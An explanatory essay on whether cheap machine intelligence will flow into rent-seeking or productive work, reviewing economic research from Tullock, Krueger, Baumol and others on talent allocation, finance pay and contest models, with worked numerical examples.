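# Will abundant machine intelligence go into rent-seeking or productive work?

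## What is rent-seeking, and how does it differ from productive work?

Rent-seeking means using labor and other resources to win or keep a transfer of wealth instead of creating wealth. A firm that pays lobbyists to press for a tariff on its rivals' goods is seeking rent, and so is a litigant who sues on a hopeless claim, expecting a settlement. Productive work adds to total output or welfare, whoever ends up with the gain. Economists have studied the difference since the late 1960s, at first in import quotas and monopolies. Much of what rent-seekers buy is skilled reading, reasoning and writing, which language models now supply cheaply. People also use these models for productive work, such as fixing software and planning experiments.

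### Tullock's argument

In economics, rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. A footballer who would play for 50,000 a year but earns two million collects a rent of 1,950,000, even if nobody schemed to get it. Skill, luck, good inventions and rules all produce rents. If a government lets only one firm import a product, that firm can sell it well above its costs, and the import licence becomes valuable.

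Suppose the licence is worth 100, and four firms, all equally good at importing, each spend 20 on lobbying for it. The winner gains 100 from customers, who pay the higher price. This transfer destroys nothing, because the firm gains exactly what the customers lose. But the lobbying has used up staff time, travel and legal drafting worth 80, which can no longer be used for anything else. Economists call the share of the prize used up in the contest, here 80 per cent, rent dissipation. Each firm's spending is reasonable, since a one-in-four chance of winning 100 is worth 25 and costs 20. If a fifth firm joined on the same terms, each firm's expected winnings would fall to 20, equal to its spending, and dissipation would be complete.

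The economist Gordon Tullock made this argument in 1967, in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, after puzzling over why estimates of the harm from monopoly were so small. Textbooks of the time divided that harm into two parts. Some customers stop buying at the higher price, and the trades that no longer happen are a loss. Others keep buying and pay more, which economists treated as a transfer rather than a loss. Their estimates of the first part were tiny. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) lists estimates that monopoly cost the United States 0.07 per cent of national product in 1929 and 0.01 per cent in 1954, and its figures for tariffs in continental Europe are all below 0.2 per cent. Either monopoly hardly mattered or economists were leaving something out. Harvey Leibenstein suggested in 1966 that firms sheltered from competition grow slack and let their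 costs rise, so that modest profits hide the damage.

Tullock thought owners would pursue profit whether or not they were protected from competition, and he looked instead at what they had spent to get that protection. A firm that earns almost nothing under competition but would earn $100 without rivals will spend $99 to drive them out, if that is enough. Its books then show a profit of $1, so a statistician looking for monopoly in them finds almost nothing, even though the firm spent $99 to become a monopoly.

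Tullock compared rent-seeking to theft. Stealing ten dollars leaves the total amount of money unchanged, but society loses because profitable stealing draws people out of useful jobs such as washing dishes, as Econlib explains. Victims also spend money on locks. Tullock counted the spending on both sides, and did the same for tariffs, where some groups pay to get protection and others pay to stop it. *The Cost of Transfers* (Tullock, 1971) extends the reasoning to charity, bargaining, government redistribution and war. So a party that only wants to keep what it has can add as much to the total loss as the party trying to take it.

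Economists were slow to see the article's point. The *American Economic Review* and the *Southern Economic Journal* rejected it as wrong, and the *Journal of Political Economy* rejected it on the grounds that its ideas were already well known. A new and rather obscure journal eventually accepted it.

Not every transfer is bad. Tullock doubted that state pensions cause much real loss, since most people pay in when young and draw out when old. The main harm he saw was that older voters concentrate on that one issue. A court award that makes a careless driver compensate an injured pedestrian is also a transfer, and most people would call it just. The term rent-seeking describes where effort goes, so it can apply even when the person seeking the money deserves it.

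### Krueger's estimates

Krueger (1974) introduced the name seven years later in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, apparently without having seen Tullock's article. Her study of import licences in India and Turkey is valuable partly because so little of the competition it describes looks like lobbying. Where a government gave out licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms built capacity they had no use for. Where it divided them among all applicants, too many small wholesalers went into business. Where officials decided case by case, firms travelled to the capital or moved there, hired officials' relatives, and paid bribes. A bribe is itself only a transfer, but bribes make government posts more lucrative, which leads more people to get the degrees those posts require and to stay unemployed while they wait for an opening.

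Krueger then found a way to estimate the cost of this activity without observing it. In her model, people leave farming to import goods, or to chase the licences to import them, until the average income in that line of work falls to the farm wage. If *w* is the farm wage, *D* the number of people who distribute imports and *S* the number who only chase licences, total income from the import trade is *w*(*D* + *S*). The distributors could have earned *wD* by farming, so the rent, which is the income above that amount, is *wS*. The licence-chasers would have earned the same *wS* by farming, so on these assumptions the rents equal the waste.

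Krueger (1974) estimated that rents in India in 1964 totalled 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 per cent of national income, and that about 70 per cent of this came from import licences. She estimated that rents from import licences alone were about 15 per cent of Turkey's national product in 1968. The Turkish estimate relies on a sample covering a tenth of imports and assumes that a 50 per cent markup would cover ordinary wholesaling. *Rent Seeking in India* (Mohammad and Whalley, 1984) applies the same shortcut to a wider set of controls and estimates rents at 30 to 45 per cent of India's national product for 1980–81.

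Such numbers measure the value of the prizes, though writers often quote them as the cost of rent-seeking. The two are equal only if competitors together spend as much as the prizes are worth. Krueger thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to observe how competitive rent-seeking is. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) rightly describes her method as giving an upper bound, though it mistakenly attributes the 7.3 per cent to Turkey. If everyone knows that a minister will give a licence worth 100 to a cousin, there may be no lobbying at all. To estimate actual spending, you also need to know how the prizes are awarded.

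### Private and social return

We can tell rent-seeking from productive work by comparing an activity's private return, which is what it earns the person doing it, with its social return, which is what it adds for everyone together. A firm in the licence contest spends 20 and expects 25, a private return of 5. The social return is minus 20, because the country gets the same imports whichever firm wins. If the firm instead spends the 20 on reorganising its warehouse, it cuts handling costs by 50, and competition forces it to pass half of the saving on to customers. The private return is again 5, so the firm has no financial reason to prefer the warehouse to the contest, even though the social return is now 30.

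The gap between private reward and social value varies in size, and either can be the larger. An inventor whom others copy may collect only a small fraction of what the invention is worth. Eli Whitney, for example, spent years trying to enforce his patent on the cotton gin and mostly failed. Economists had long concluded from cases like this that private individuals do too little research. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that they may also do too much, because knowledge that is true and costly to acquire can enrich its owner without benefiting society.

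Hirshleifer's example has a single good, corn. Everyone has 100 units today. Next year everyone will harvest 200 units if the weather is good, which has a probability of 60 per cent, and 80 units if it is bad. People can trade claims to one unit of next year's corn that are valid only in good weather or only in bad weather. With his figures, a good-weather claim sells for 0.3 units of today's corn and a bad-weather claim for 0.5.

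If one person learns for certain that the weather will be good, that person's 80 claims to corn in bad weather become worthless. Nobody else knows this, so the forecaster can still sell them for 40 units of today's corn and use those to buy 133 more good-weather claims. The forecaster then ends up with 333 units next year instead of 200, and the extra 133 come out of the neighbours' harvests. If everyone instead learns the forecast at the same moment, the price of bad-weather claims drops to zero, the price of good-weather claims rises to 0.5, and each person eats 200 units, the same as without the forecast. Hirshleifer concluded that the community as a whole should pay nothing for it.

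That result assumes that people can respond to the weather only by trading. Hirshleifer next let each person give up one unit of corn today to grow either 25 extra units in good weather or 24 in bad. At the original prices, the bad-weather crop is worth 12 units of today's corn and the good-weather crop 7.5, so everyone plants for bad weather. Even someone who secretly knows the weather will be good does this, because claims on the bad-weather crop still sell at the old price. Once the forecast is public, everyone plants for good weather instead, and there is more corn to eat. So information has social value when it reaches people who can still act on it, and a trader who has already bet on it has good reason to spread it.

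Even then the reward for being first can be far larger than the benefit to everyone else. Hirshleifer imagined a horse race that costs $100 to run and yields $5 worth of knowledge about which horse to breed from. An owner who expects to win $90 on a bet could not cover the cost alone, but several owners, each sure that a different horse will win, would gladly share it. He concluded that when people can use information to change what they produce, they may or may not spend too much on it, depending on the case.

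### Why whole professions do not sort

Rent-seeking can't be separated from productive work by occupation, with lawyers, traders and lobbyists on one side and engineers on the other. Krueger observed that firms do not generally specialise in rent-seeking, which is "one part of an economic activity". The importers she described both shipped goods and sought licences.

Law is the clearest case of a field that includes both productive work and rent-seeking. Companies trade with strangers because courts enforce contracts, and laws against theft keep people in useful jobs. The prospect of a negligence suit can lead a factory to put guards on its machines. But a lawyer who drafts a supply contract may also file a motion whose only purpose is to exhaust the other side's budget.

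Hirshleifer's distinction also roughly applies to finance. An analyst who works out that a borrower is more likely to default than other investors think may steer money towards a better project. A firm that pays to react a millisecond sooner to an announcement everyone is about to read mostly moves profit from one trader to another.

Lobbying is harder to judge because the same conversation can include both productive work and rent-seeking. Legislators who draft a rule on food packaging seldom know how it would affect a cannery, and the canners' lobbyist may be the person who tells them. The same lobbyist may then ask for an exemption that shuts out foreign cans. Money spent on stopping a bad tariff is also hard to judge. The economists Ronald Findlay and Stanislaw Wellisz, following Tullock, note that both sides of a tariff fight use up scarce resources, but the side that blocks the tariff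 also saves the trades the tariff would have prevented.

Headcounts by profession are therefore a crude measure, but economists who study which professions talented people choose, and how much those choices reduce growth, have often had little else to work with.

### What is getting cheaper

Here, abundant machine intelligence means a steep fall in the price of a unit of cognitive work, such as reading a contract, drafting a reply or checking a calculation. The best-known estimate, from the research group Epoch AI, is that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on each of five tests, which covered mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75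 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

Prices have fallen at uneven rates, 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game puzzles. The price of a newly reached level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but less than 5-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that vary even more, from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics competition to 1,000-fold on some measures.

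Benchmark scores are a stand-in for work that people pay for, as Roodman and Bye acknowledge, and the choice of measure can change the answer. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) built a quality-adjusted price index from the posted prices of 3,208 models, and the index fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer reasoning models use more tokens (the chunks of text by which sellers charge), and this increase outpaced the drop in the price per token.

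These findings are compatible because Epoch AI holds the job fixed and looks for the cheapest model that can do it, while Zhu's per-task figure also reflects how much longer newer models work on each task. A standard appeal letter is a fixed job for which last year's quality is good enough, so Epoch AI's rate is the better guide. A brief that has to beat an opponent's is less of a fixed job, because the opponent can buy the newest model too.

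When something gets this much cheaper, people usually buy more of it. The question is whether the extra cognition will go to uses whose social return is at least as large as the private one, or to uses that pay their owners mainly at someone else's expense. Because the question is about the added thinking, the answer may differ from how people use AI on average today. If lobbying that used to cost each of the four firms in the earlier example 20 now costs 2, they might each buy the same amount as before, which would free 72 for other work. They might instead each buy ten times as much, or forty more firms that found 20 too expensive might decide that the licence is worth trying for at 2.

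## Why do talented people go into zero-sum work, and what has it cost?

Human talent, like machine intelligence, can be put to productive or unproductive use, and economists have already studied how people choose between the two. An able graduate can design pumps or fight patent suits, and the better-paid job does not always benefit society more. Research on this choice, much of it from the early 1990s, explains why so many capable people end up competing over existing wealth and gives some rough estimates of the cost.

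### Baumol's rules of the game

In *Entrepreneurship* (1990), the economist William Baumol argued that enterprising people are always around and that what changes is how they can get ahead. Commentators often blamed a stagnant economy on a fading spirit of enterprise. Baumol called this explanation a counsel of despair, because no government knows how to revive a spirit. He defined an entrepreneur as anyone who is inventive in adding to their own wealth, power or prestige, whether or not they make anything. That includes a merchant who opens a new market, a lawyer who discovers an unused legal manoeuvre for diverting money to a client, and a baron who seizes a neighbour's castle. In Baumol's terms the merchant's enterprise is productive, the lawyer's is unproductive and the baron's is destructive, since fighting uses up wealth as well as moving it.

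Baumol accepted that the supply of enterprise varies between societies, but thought that its division between productive and unproductive activities varies much more. That division depends on what he called the rules of the game, the money and standing that a society attaches to each way of getting ahead. Governments can change laws much faster than they can change people's character, so he found this account more hopeful, as well as more accurate, than one based on the supply of enterprise.

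Rome was one of his cases. Wealthy Romans had no objection to money, but the respectable ways to get it were land, lending and politics. Cicero was an honest governor of Cilicia, and he still made a lawful profit of 2.2 million sesterces during his term, more than three times what he once described as a luxurious annual income. Trade was largely the business of freed slaves, who carried a social stigma for life. The Romans had the water mill by the first century BC, but there is little evidence that they used it much before the third century AD, or that its use was general before the fifth.

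The same machine spread quickly in medieval Europe. By the early fourteenth century, 68 mills stood on less than a mile of the Seine in Paris, and mills across the region ground grain, sawed timber and worked furnace bellows. The rewards had changed by then. Towns had won protection from arbitrary taxes and confiscation, the church and the crown had curbed private warfare, and the Cistercian monks, who built and improved many mills, were exempt from tolls and tithes.

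Baumol's account of imperial China involves something closer to talent in the modern sense. The empire gave its highest rewards to people who passed examinations heavy in Confucian philosophy and calligraphy. Under the Sung dynasty, the examinations took place every three years, and only several hundred candidates in the whole country passed each time. Success could bring a government post and a higher standing than any merchant could reach, however rich. Salaries were low, so officials recovered the cost of their long studies from the people they governed. Merchants who made fortunes spent them on preparing their sons for the examinations.

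Historians dispute much of this, as Baumol acknowledged. He worked from secondary sources and said his cases made his argument plausible but did not prove it. The evidence for Roman stagnation is spotty, and some historians think it understates how much Romans cared about improving their farms. Others attribute the slow spread of the water mill to plentiful slaves. Baumol replied that slaves cost money to keep, so an owner who wanted wealth would still have gained by using water power. Historians also have no settled explanation for the monks' enterprise, though one suggestion is that they wanted to spend less time on manual work and more on prayer. Rome, China and medieval France differed in so many other ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of rewards.

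The same mill owner also often did both productive and zero-sum work. The Cistercians would build a water mill and then go to court to stop their neighbours from using animal-driven mills. The operators of two dams on the same river sued each other from the late thirteenth century until the early fifteenth, when the upstream operator ran out of money for court fees.

Baumol's modern example was antitrust law. American law lets a firm that wins an antitrust suit collect three times its damages, which gives firms a strong incentive to sue rivals. In Japan at the time, a firm first needed permission from the Fair Trade Commission, which rarely gave it. That rule would have kept the number of lawsuits down in any country, though people usually attributed Japan's small number to a national dislike of litigation.

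### Where ability pays most

Baumol's argument leaves open the possibility that rent-seeking attracts people who would never have started a useful business, in which case the economy would lose only their time. In *The Allocation of Talent*, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991) explain why rent-seeking competes with productive enterprise for the same people, especially the most able.

A great singer has one gift and would earn far less doing anything else. Other people have general intelligence and energy, and could become one of the best in law, government, business or the army. They will tend to choose the occupation in which being slightly better than the next person pays most. In the model of Murphy and colleagues, an employee of ability *A* earns *wA*, where *w* is the wage, so someone twice as able earns twice as much. A person of ability *A* who starts a firm and hires staff *H* earns

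*sAF*(*H*) − *wH*,

where *s* is the level of technology that all firms share and *F* describes how output grows with staff. The founder's ability multiplies the firm's revenue but leaves the wage bill unchanged.

Suppose, for example, that *s* and *w* both equal 1 and *F*(*H*) is twice the square root of *H*. A founder of ability 1 does best with a staff of 1, taking in 2, paying out 1 and keeping 1. A founder of ability 2 with the same staff takes in 4 and keeps 3. Hiring a staff of 4 instead brings in 8 and leaves 4 after wages, so doubling ability quadruples income.

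How steeply income rises with ability depends on how quickly the returns to extra staff diminish. If output grows in proportion to *H* to the power *θ*, where *θ* is below 1, the founder's best profit grows in proportion to *A* to the power 1/(1 − *θ*). With *θ* at one half, as in the example, income rises with the square of ability. With *θ* at three quarters, it rises with the fourth power, so doubling ability multiplies income by 16. The most able people therefore go into the activity where returns diminish most slowly as they expand. For example, a surgeon can operate for at most 16 hours a day, while an inventor can sell a product based on one idea to everyone.

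Murphy and colleagues add two influences on where talented people work that are not in their equations. One is the size of the market. A gifted athlete would rather be the tenth-best tennis player in the world than the best volleyball player, because far more people pay to watch tennis. The other is how much of the gain the talented person keeps. They suggest that the car industry attracted a lot of talent in its early days, when an able engineer could start a firm, and attracts less now that engineers work in large teams where nobody can tell who deserves the credit.

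In the model, rent-seekers take a fraction *T* of every firm's profit through bribes, fees or lawsuits, and divide it among themselves according to ability and staff. If production scales better than rent-seeking, the ablest people still run firms. Rent-seeking absorbs staff and some of the less able founders, so the country is poorer than it would be without rent-seeking, but it grows just as fast. If rent-seeking scales better, the ablest people become rent-seekers and growth slows.

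The effect on growth comes from the further assumption that each generation's technology is the previous generation's multiplied by the ability of its best founder. Suppose the ablest person in the country could raise productivity by 4 per cent in each period but becomes a rent-seeker, and the best remaining founder can manage only 2 per cent. After 35 periods output has doubled, when it could almost have quadrupled. Cutting *T* helps because the least committed rent-seekers return to business, and the best founder is then abler than before. The ablest person, however, leaves rent-seeking only if production comes to scale better.

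Murphy and colleagues thought that in most countries, through most of history, rent-seeking had been the better career. They thought this was partly because rent-seekers fight over accumulated wealth, such as land, companies and public treasuries, whereas an innovator gets a share of one market for a limited time. Governments have also often kept firms small, for instance by limiting factory capacity, while officials with wide discretion could collect as much as they liked. And in law and speculation it is easy to see who won and reward them, which they thought was probably the most important reason in the United States.

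The model is a simplified one in which ability is a single number, growth depends on one person, and rent-seeking adds nothing to output. Murphy and colleagues say the last assumption doesn't accurately describe finance, law and organised religion, which all do some productive work. They expect trading to make prices more accurate, but they expect most of the profit to come from less astute traders.

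### How rent-seeking can feed on itself

In most lines of work, extra entrants drive down the pay until people stop joining. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Why Is Rent-Seeking So Costly to Growth?*, argue that rent-seeking can instead become more attractive relative to production as more people do it. They give three reasons. Once a country has a legal code, each further lawsuit is cheap to bring. People who are attacked have to pay for defence, which creates more work of the same kind. And a thief or a corrupt official runs less risk when there are many others.

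They set this out in a model of a farming economy, which has one outcome with no rent-seeking and another in which rent-seeking has driven everyone's income down to subsistence. Invented figures show how both can last. Suppose a farmer who grows crops for market earns 10, and one who grows only food for the household, which nobody can steal, earns 4. A raider can take up to 6 from the market farmers. If nobody raids, a market farmer who became a raider would give up 10 to gain 6, so nobody starts. But if there is already one raider for every market farmer, each farmer is left with 4 while each raider gets 6, so more farmers turn to raiding. This continues until there are three raiders for every two market farmers. Raiders can't take more than 6 from each farmer without driving the farmer out of the market, so each raider now gets only 4. Everyone then earns 4, and nobody gains by changing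 occupation.

The tipping point is two raiders for every three farmers. Below that ratio, farming pays better and raiders return to it, while above it, raiding pays better and spreads.

Now suppose the government improves policing a little, so that a raider can take at most 5. The tipping point rises to one raider per farmer, which makes a peaceful country safer. But nothing changes in a country stuck at three raiders to two farmers, since each raider there was taking only 4. Policing helps such a country only if it limits each raider to less than 4. This is why Murphy and colleagues concluded in 1993 that minor improvements in property rights would not move a country out of the bad outcome.

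They also argued that rent-seeking by officials hurts new firms most. An innovator needs permits and licences that an established producer already has, and usually has no lobby or cash for bribes. Innovative projects are also long and risky, so an official can wait to see which ones succeed and then demand a share. They supported these claims with examples, including Peru and post-communist Russia, but did not test them statistically.

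### Do countries with more lawyers grow more slowly?

The 1991 paper included a statistical test. Murphy and colleagues could not directly observe where talented people went, so they used university enrolment in 1970, with the share of students taking law as a proxy for rent-seeking and the share taking engineering as a proxy for productive enterprise. They compared these shares with growth in income per head between 1970 and 1985 in 91 countries. They then repeated the comparison for the 55 countries with at least 10,000 students, because small countries often send their students abroad and may keep poorer records.

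The table gives the estimated change in annual growth, in percentage points, associated with a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of students in each subject, which would roughly double the average share. Standard errors are in brackets. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error is hard to distinguish from zero.

| Countries and what the regression allows for | Engineering | Law |
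|---|---|---|
| 91 countries, income in 1960 | +0.54 (0.27) | −0.31 (0.25) |
| 55 countries, income in 1960 | +1.25 (0.37) | −0.65 (0.49) |
| 91 countries, also investment, schooling, government spending and coups | −0.10 (0.23) | −0.24 (0.20) |
| 55 countries, also investment, schooling, government spending and coups | +0.54 (0.34) | −0.78 (0.40) |

All four law estimates are negative, which fits the theory, but only the last comes close to statistical significance, and it depends on dropping 36 countries. The engineering effect is clear before the regression controls for investment and schooling. With those controls, it shrinks by more than half in one sample and vanishes in the other. Countries with many engineering students also invested more and sent more children to school, so engineering enrolment may just be a sign of a country that does many things well.

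Causation could also run the other way. Students have more reason to study engineering in a country whose factories are already expanding, and law may look like the safer choice where industry offers few jobs. Measuring enrolment at the start of the period does not remove this problem, because an economy already industrialising in 1970 would have had both the engineering students and the later growth. Enrolment is also not the same as occupation, since many graduates work in other fields, and lawyers do different work in different countries.

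Murphy and colleagues expected law enrolment to be linked to lower investment if rent-seekers mainly take capital from its owners, and were surprised to find no significant link. They took this as a sign that lawyers slow growth chiefly because they are not working as innovators. The data are consistent with that reading, but also with there being no effect at all. They warned that the relationships were not necessarily causal, but concluded that "Lawyers are indeed bad, and engineers good, for growth". The regressions support a much weaker claim, that the pattern leans in the direction the theory predicts.

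### Finance pay and deregulation

Finance is a better-documented case of talented people following rewards. *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012) traces pay and skills in American finance from 1909 to 2006. Until 1990, people in finance earned about the same as people with similar education elsewhere. By 2006 they earned 50 per cent more on average, and top executives in finance earned 250 per cent more than their counterparts elsewhere. Jobs in finance were complex, highly skilled and well paid before 1940 and again after 1985, but less so in between.

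Part of this premium pays for risk. Philippon and Reshef found that changes in earnings risk can explain about half of the rise in the average premium, and changes in firm size can explain about a fifth of the premium for executives. In an earlier version, *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Financial Industry* (2009), they estimated that rents accounted for 30 to 50 per cent of the recent pay gap between finance and the rest of the private sector. The premium helps explain why graduates wanted these jobs, but it can't measure how much of the work was zero-sum, because rare skill also earns a rent.

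Talented people did move into finance. A group made up roughly of financial managers, analysts, advisers and traders grew from 0.35 to 0.87 per cent of American workers between 1980 and 2005, while its pay rose from 1.09 to 3.62 times that of the rest of the nonfarm economy. Among men who graduated from Harvard around 1990, careers in finance were 50 per cent more common than careers in academia, whereas twenty years earlier academic careers had been far more common.

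Deregulation may explain this. Philippon and Reshef found that skill, job complexity and pay in finance all rose with deregulation, across periods, places and branches of the industry. The timing fits Baumol's account well. But demand for financial services was also changing when America deregulated. Deregulation could also be partly a result of the boom, since a prosperous industry can lobby for looser rules.

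*Wages and Human Capital in Finance* (Boustanifar, Grant and Reshef, 2016) compares a set of developed economies between 1970 and 2005. Finance became more skilled and better paid in most of them, but not all. The study found that the most important factors behind finance pay were deregulation, the opening of financial markets across borders, and the concentration of banking. Finance employed on average 5.4 per cent of skilled private-sector workers, yet its pay accounted for 36 per cent of the increase in the overall pay advantage of skilled workers. A 2014 version of the paper found that investment in information technology had no robust effect and that high finance pay drew skilled immigrants into the industry.

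Comparing countries helps rule out causes that affected all of them at once, such as better computers. It is weaker evidence than an experiment, because governments chose when to deregulate and may have done so when finance was about to grow anyway. It also doesn't show what the new recruits would otherwise have done. Hiring an immigrant to a trading desk is a loss to engineering if they leave an engineering job to take it, but not if they would otherwise have worked in another country's bank.

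High pay in finance also affected regulators. The University of Virginia, reporting on the 2009 version of their paper, quotes Philippon and Reshef as saying that regulators could not attract or keep highly skilled financial workers and so could not understand the industry well enough to supervise it.

### What each profession adds or takes

In *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (2015, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2017), Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl used other researchers' work to estimate the gap between private and social return for whole professions. They needed the estimates to work out how taxes should steer people between careers. The table shows the main estimates for the United States in 2005 as percentages of total income.

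| Profession | Income it earned | Net effect on everyone else | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1.8 | +16.7 | What people would pay for the longer lives that medical research made possible |
| Teaching | 3.2 | +7.3 | Extra earnings from a year of schooling, less teachers' pay |
| Engineering | 3.9 | +0.6 | The 1991 regressions on students |
| Law | 2.1 | −0.2 | The 1991 regressions on students |
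| Finance | 4.3 | −1.4 | Fees of actively managed investments above those of passive ones |
| Management | 12.9 | 0 | A model in which chief executives earn what they contribute |

On these figures, each dollar earned in finance costs other people about 33 cents and each dollar earned in law costs them about 10 cents, while each dollar earned in research brings them more than nine dollars.

Lockwood and colleagues call the estimates highly uncertain. The law figure comes from the same student regressions, so it doesn't independently support them. Lockwood and colleagues also treated the regression result as a one-time change in the level of income, although the original paper was about growth, and a lasting effect on growth would cost far more. For the finance figure, they count every dollar that investors pay to beat the market as waste, citing a study that found share and bond prices became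 no better at predicting company earnings after 1960, even as the industry grew enormously. But finance also does work such as lending, which fund fees don't reflect.

The research figure is based entirely on medicine. Other methods put the benefit of research at 5.4 per cent of total income, or 2.7 per cent if only gains to nearby firms are counted. Even the lowest estimate is about $1.50 for every dollar that researchers earn. If chief executives' pay largely reflects their bargaining power, as a rival theory holds, the figure for management is −7.7 per cent instead of zero. Lockwood and colleagues assigned zero to medicine, sales, property and the arts because they found no usable estimate and assumed that private bargaining tends to remove such side effects.

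The estimates also give one figure per profession, which combines its productive work with its rent-seeking, so we can't tell from them what would happen if only one of the two became cheaper.

The direct damage from law and finance comes to 1.6 per cent of income, and the possible gains from research and teaching are many times larger. These figures have weaknesses, but they suggest that when a talented person goes into zero-sum work, the main loss is probably the research or teaching they could have done instead. If a lawyer would otherwise have sold houses, the estimates imply almost no loss beyond the direct damage of ten cents on the dollar.

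### What changes when the talent is a machine

Baumol's main point largely applies to AI. A firm that buys cognitive work has the same reason an ambitious Roman had to direct effort to wherever the private return is highest, whatever the social return. Murphy and colleagues saw an advantage in legal and financial work because its results are easy to observe, and this also applies to AI. A buyer can more easily tell whether a model won an insurance appeal or made money on a trade than whether it improved a long research project.

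The loss to growth in the 1991 model is different because it depends on talent being scarce. The ablest person can hold only one job, so someone who becomes a litigator can't also be founding a company. A law firm and a laboratory can run copies of the same language model at once. They do compete for computing power, and if chips were scarce enough, heavy use by rent-seekers would raise the price for everyone else. That would be a milder version of the old problem, since more computing power can be built, but people of exceptional ability can't be produced on demand.

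People will still choose careers, and AI may change which ones attract the most talented. In the 1991 model, income rises faster with ability in fields where a person can direct more staff before returns diminish. A person may be able to run a much larger operation with machines than with staff who must be hired and supervised. If that is easier in litigation than in engineering, the ablest graduates will have a stronger reason to become litigators, even though the machines are available in both fields.

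The change could help regulators. An agency that can't match a bank's salaries can buy the same model at the same price, if its budget and purchasing rules allow it.

The largest difference between human and machine talent is in what limits rent-seeking. A person who takes up a contest gives up other work, so the contest has to pay better than anything else that person could do. A lawyer who earns $300 an hour drafting contracts will not spend an hour recovering a disputed $200 bill, but someone with access to a model that can do the job for $2 will. A $200 design problem that no engineer had time for also becomes worth solving. Each use of AI only has to earn more than its own price, so many small tasks, both rent-seeking and productive, become worth doing.

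In the farming example, people's other opportunities protected the peaceful country. Nobody there became a raider, because it meant giving up 10 to take 6. If a farmer can buy a machine for 0.5 that raids as well as a person, he can keep farming, send out the machine and gain 5.5, so the peaceful outcome no longer holds. Raiding grows until each machine takes only what it costs, which happens at 12 machines for every market farmer. With human raiders, the country was safe as long as a raider could take less than 10. With machines, the law has to keep the take below 0.5, unless farmers can protect themselves as cheaply with machines of their own.

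## When everyone's thinking gets cheaper, do contests waste more?

In the farming example only the raiders had machines, but in most real contests both sides can buy the same AI model. In the simplest case of the standard economic analysis, when effort gets cheaper, each side buys more of it and spends the same amount as before. Whether contests become more wasteful depends on factors this case leaves out.

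### The Tullock contest

In 1980 Tullock modeled a contest as a kind of lottery. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) quotes his remark that it had "much resemblance to a court trial". Each side puts in effort, such as hours of research or pages of argument, and each unit of effort works like a lottery ticket. A side holding three of the four tickets wins three times in four, and no side gets back what it spent.

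Let *V* be the value of the prize, *n* the number of rivals and *c* the price of a unit of effort. If one rival buys *x* units and each of the others buys *y*, the first rival wins with probability

*x*ʳ / (*x*ʳ + (*n* − 1)*y*ʳ).

The exponent *r* is the contest's decisiveness, or how strongly extra effort improves the odds of winning. A side that puts in twice as much effort as its only opponent wins 59 per cent of the time if *r* is 0.5, 67 per cent if *r* is 1 and 80 per cent if *r* is 2.

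Each rival keeps buying until the next unit adds only as much to its expected winnings as it costs. This happens when

*V* · *r* · *x*ʳ⁻¹ · (*n* − 1)*y*ʳ / (*x*ʳ + (*n* − 1)*y*ʳ)² = *c*.

Equal rivals end up buying equal amounts, so we can put *x* in place of *y*. The left side then shrinks to *r*(*n* − 1)*V*/(*n*²*x*), and

*x* = *r*(*n* − 1)*V* / (*n*²*c*).

Each rival spends *cx*, so together they spend *r*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*, which does not depend on the price *c*. Corchón derives the same total in *The theory of contests*.

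When two rivals compete for a prize of 100 and *r* = 1, each spends 25 whether a unit costs 10 or 1. At the lower price, each buys 25 units instead of 2.5. Total spending stays at 50 and each side still wins half the time, but whoever reads the filings now has 50 units to get through instead of 5.

The price of a page doesn't change how much each side spends, because the odds depend only on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. If the sides are level and one files 1 per cent more, its chance of winning rises by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth 0.25 when the prize is 100. Filing more is worthwhile as long as 1 per cent of the side's spending is less than 0.25, so it stops at 25, however many pages that buys.

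According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), the formula holds as long as *r* is no larger than *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 2 for two rivals and close to 1 for a large field. Above that limit, rivals who followed the formula would lose money on average. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) shows that two rivals then vary their spending unpredictably and together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth. The price still makes no difference. In the extreme case, where the higher spender always wins, *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries) shows that two rivals together spend more than the prize is worth half the time.

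Laboratory evidence roughly fits the spending formula. In an experiment by Millner and Pratt, which Baye and colleagues reanalysed, pairs of people competed for a prize worth $8. When *r* was 1, each pair spent an average of 56 per cent of the prize's value, against a predicted 50. When *r* was 3, they spent 84 per cent, against a prediction at or near 100. The price of effort was the same in both versions, so the experiment did not test whether it matters.

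Few real disputes start even, because one side usually has the better case, a situation Corchón also covers. Suppose the stronger side would win 90 per cent of the time if both put in the same effort. With equal prices and *r* = 1, both do put in the same effort, and together they spend 18 instead of 50, since effort can do less to change the result. Cheaper effort changes the number of pages but not the total spending or each side's chance of winning.

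### When only one side has the cheaper tool

The result changes if the price falls for one side alone. The table uses the same prize of 100 and *r* = 1.

| Price of a unit for A / B | Units bought by A / B | Total spending | A's chance of winning | Expected net gain of A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 10 | 2.5 / 2.5 | 50 | 50% | 25 / 25 |
| 1 / 10 | 8.3 / 0.8 | 16.5 | 91% | 82.6 / 0.8 |
| 1 / 1 | 25 / 25 | 50 | 50% | 25 / 25 |

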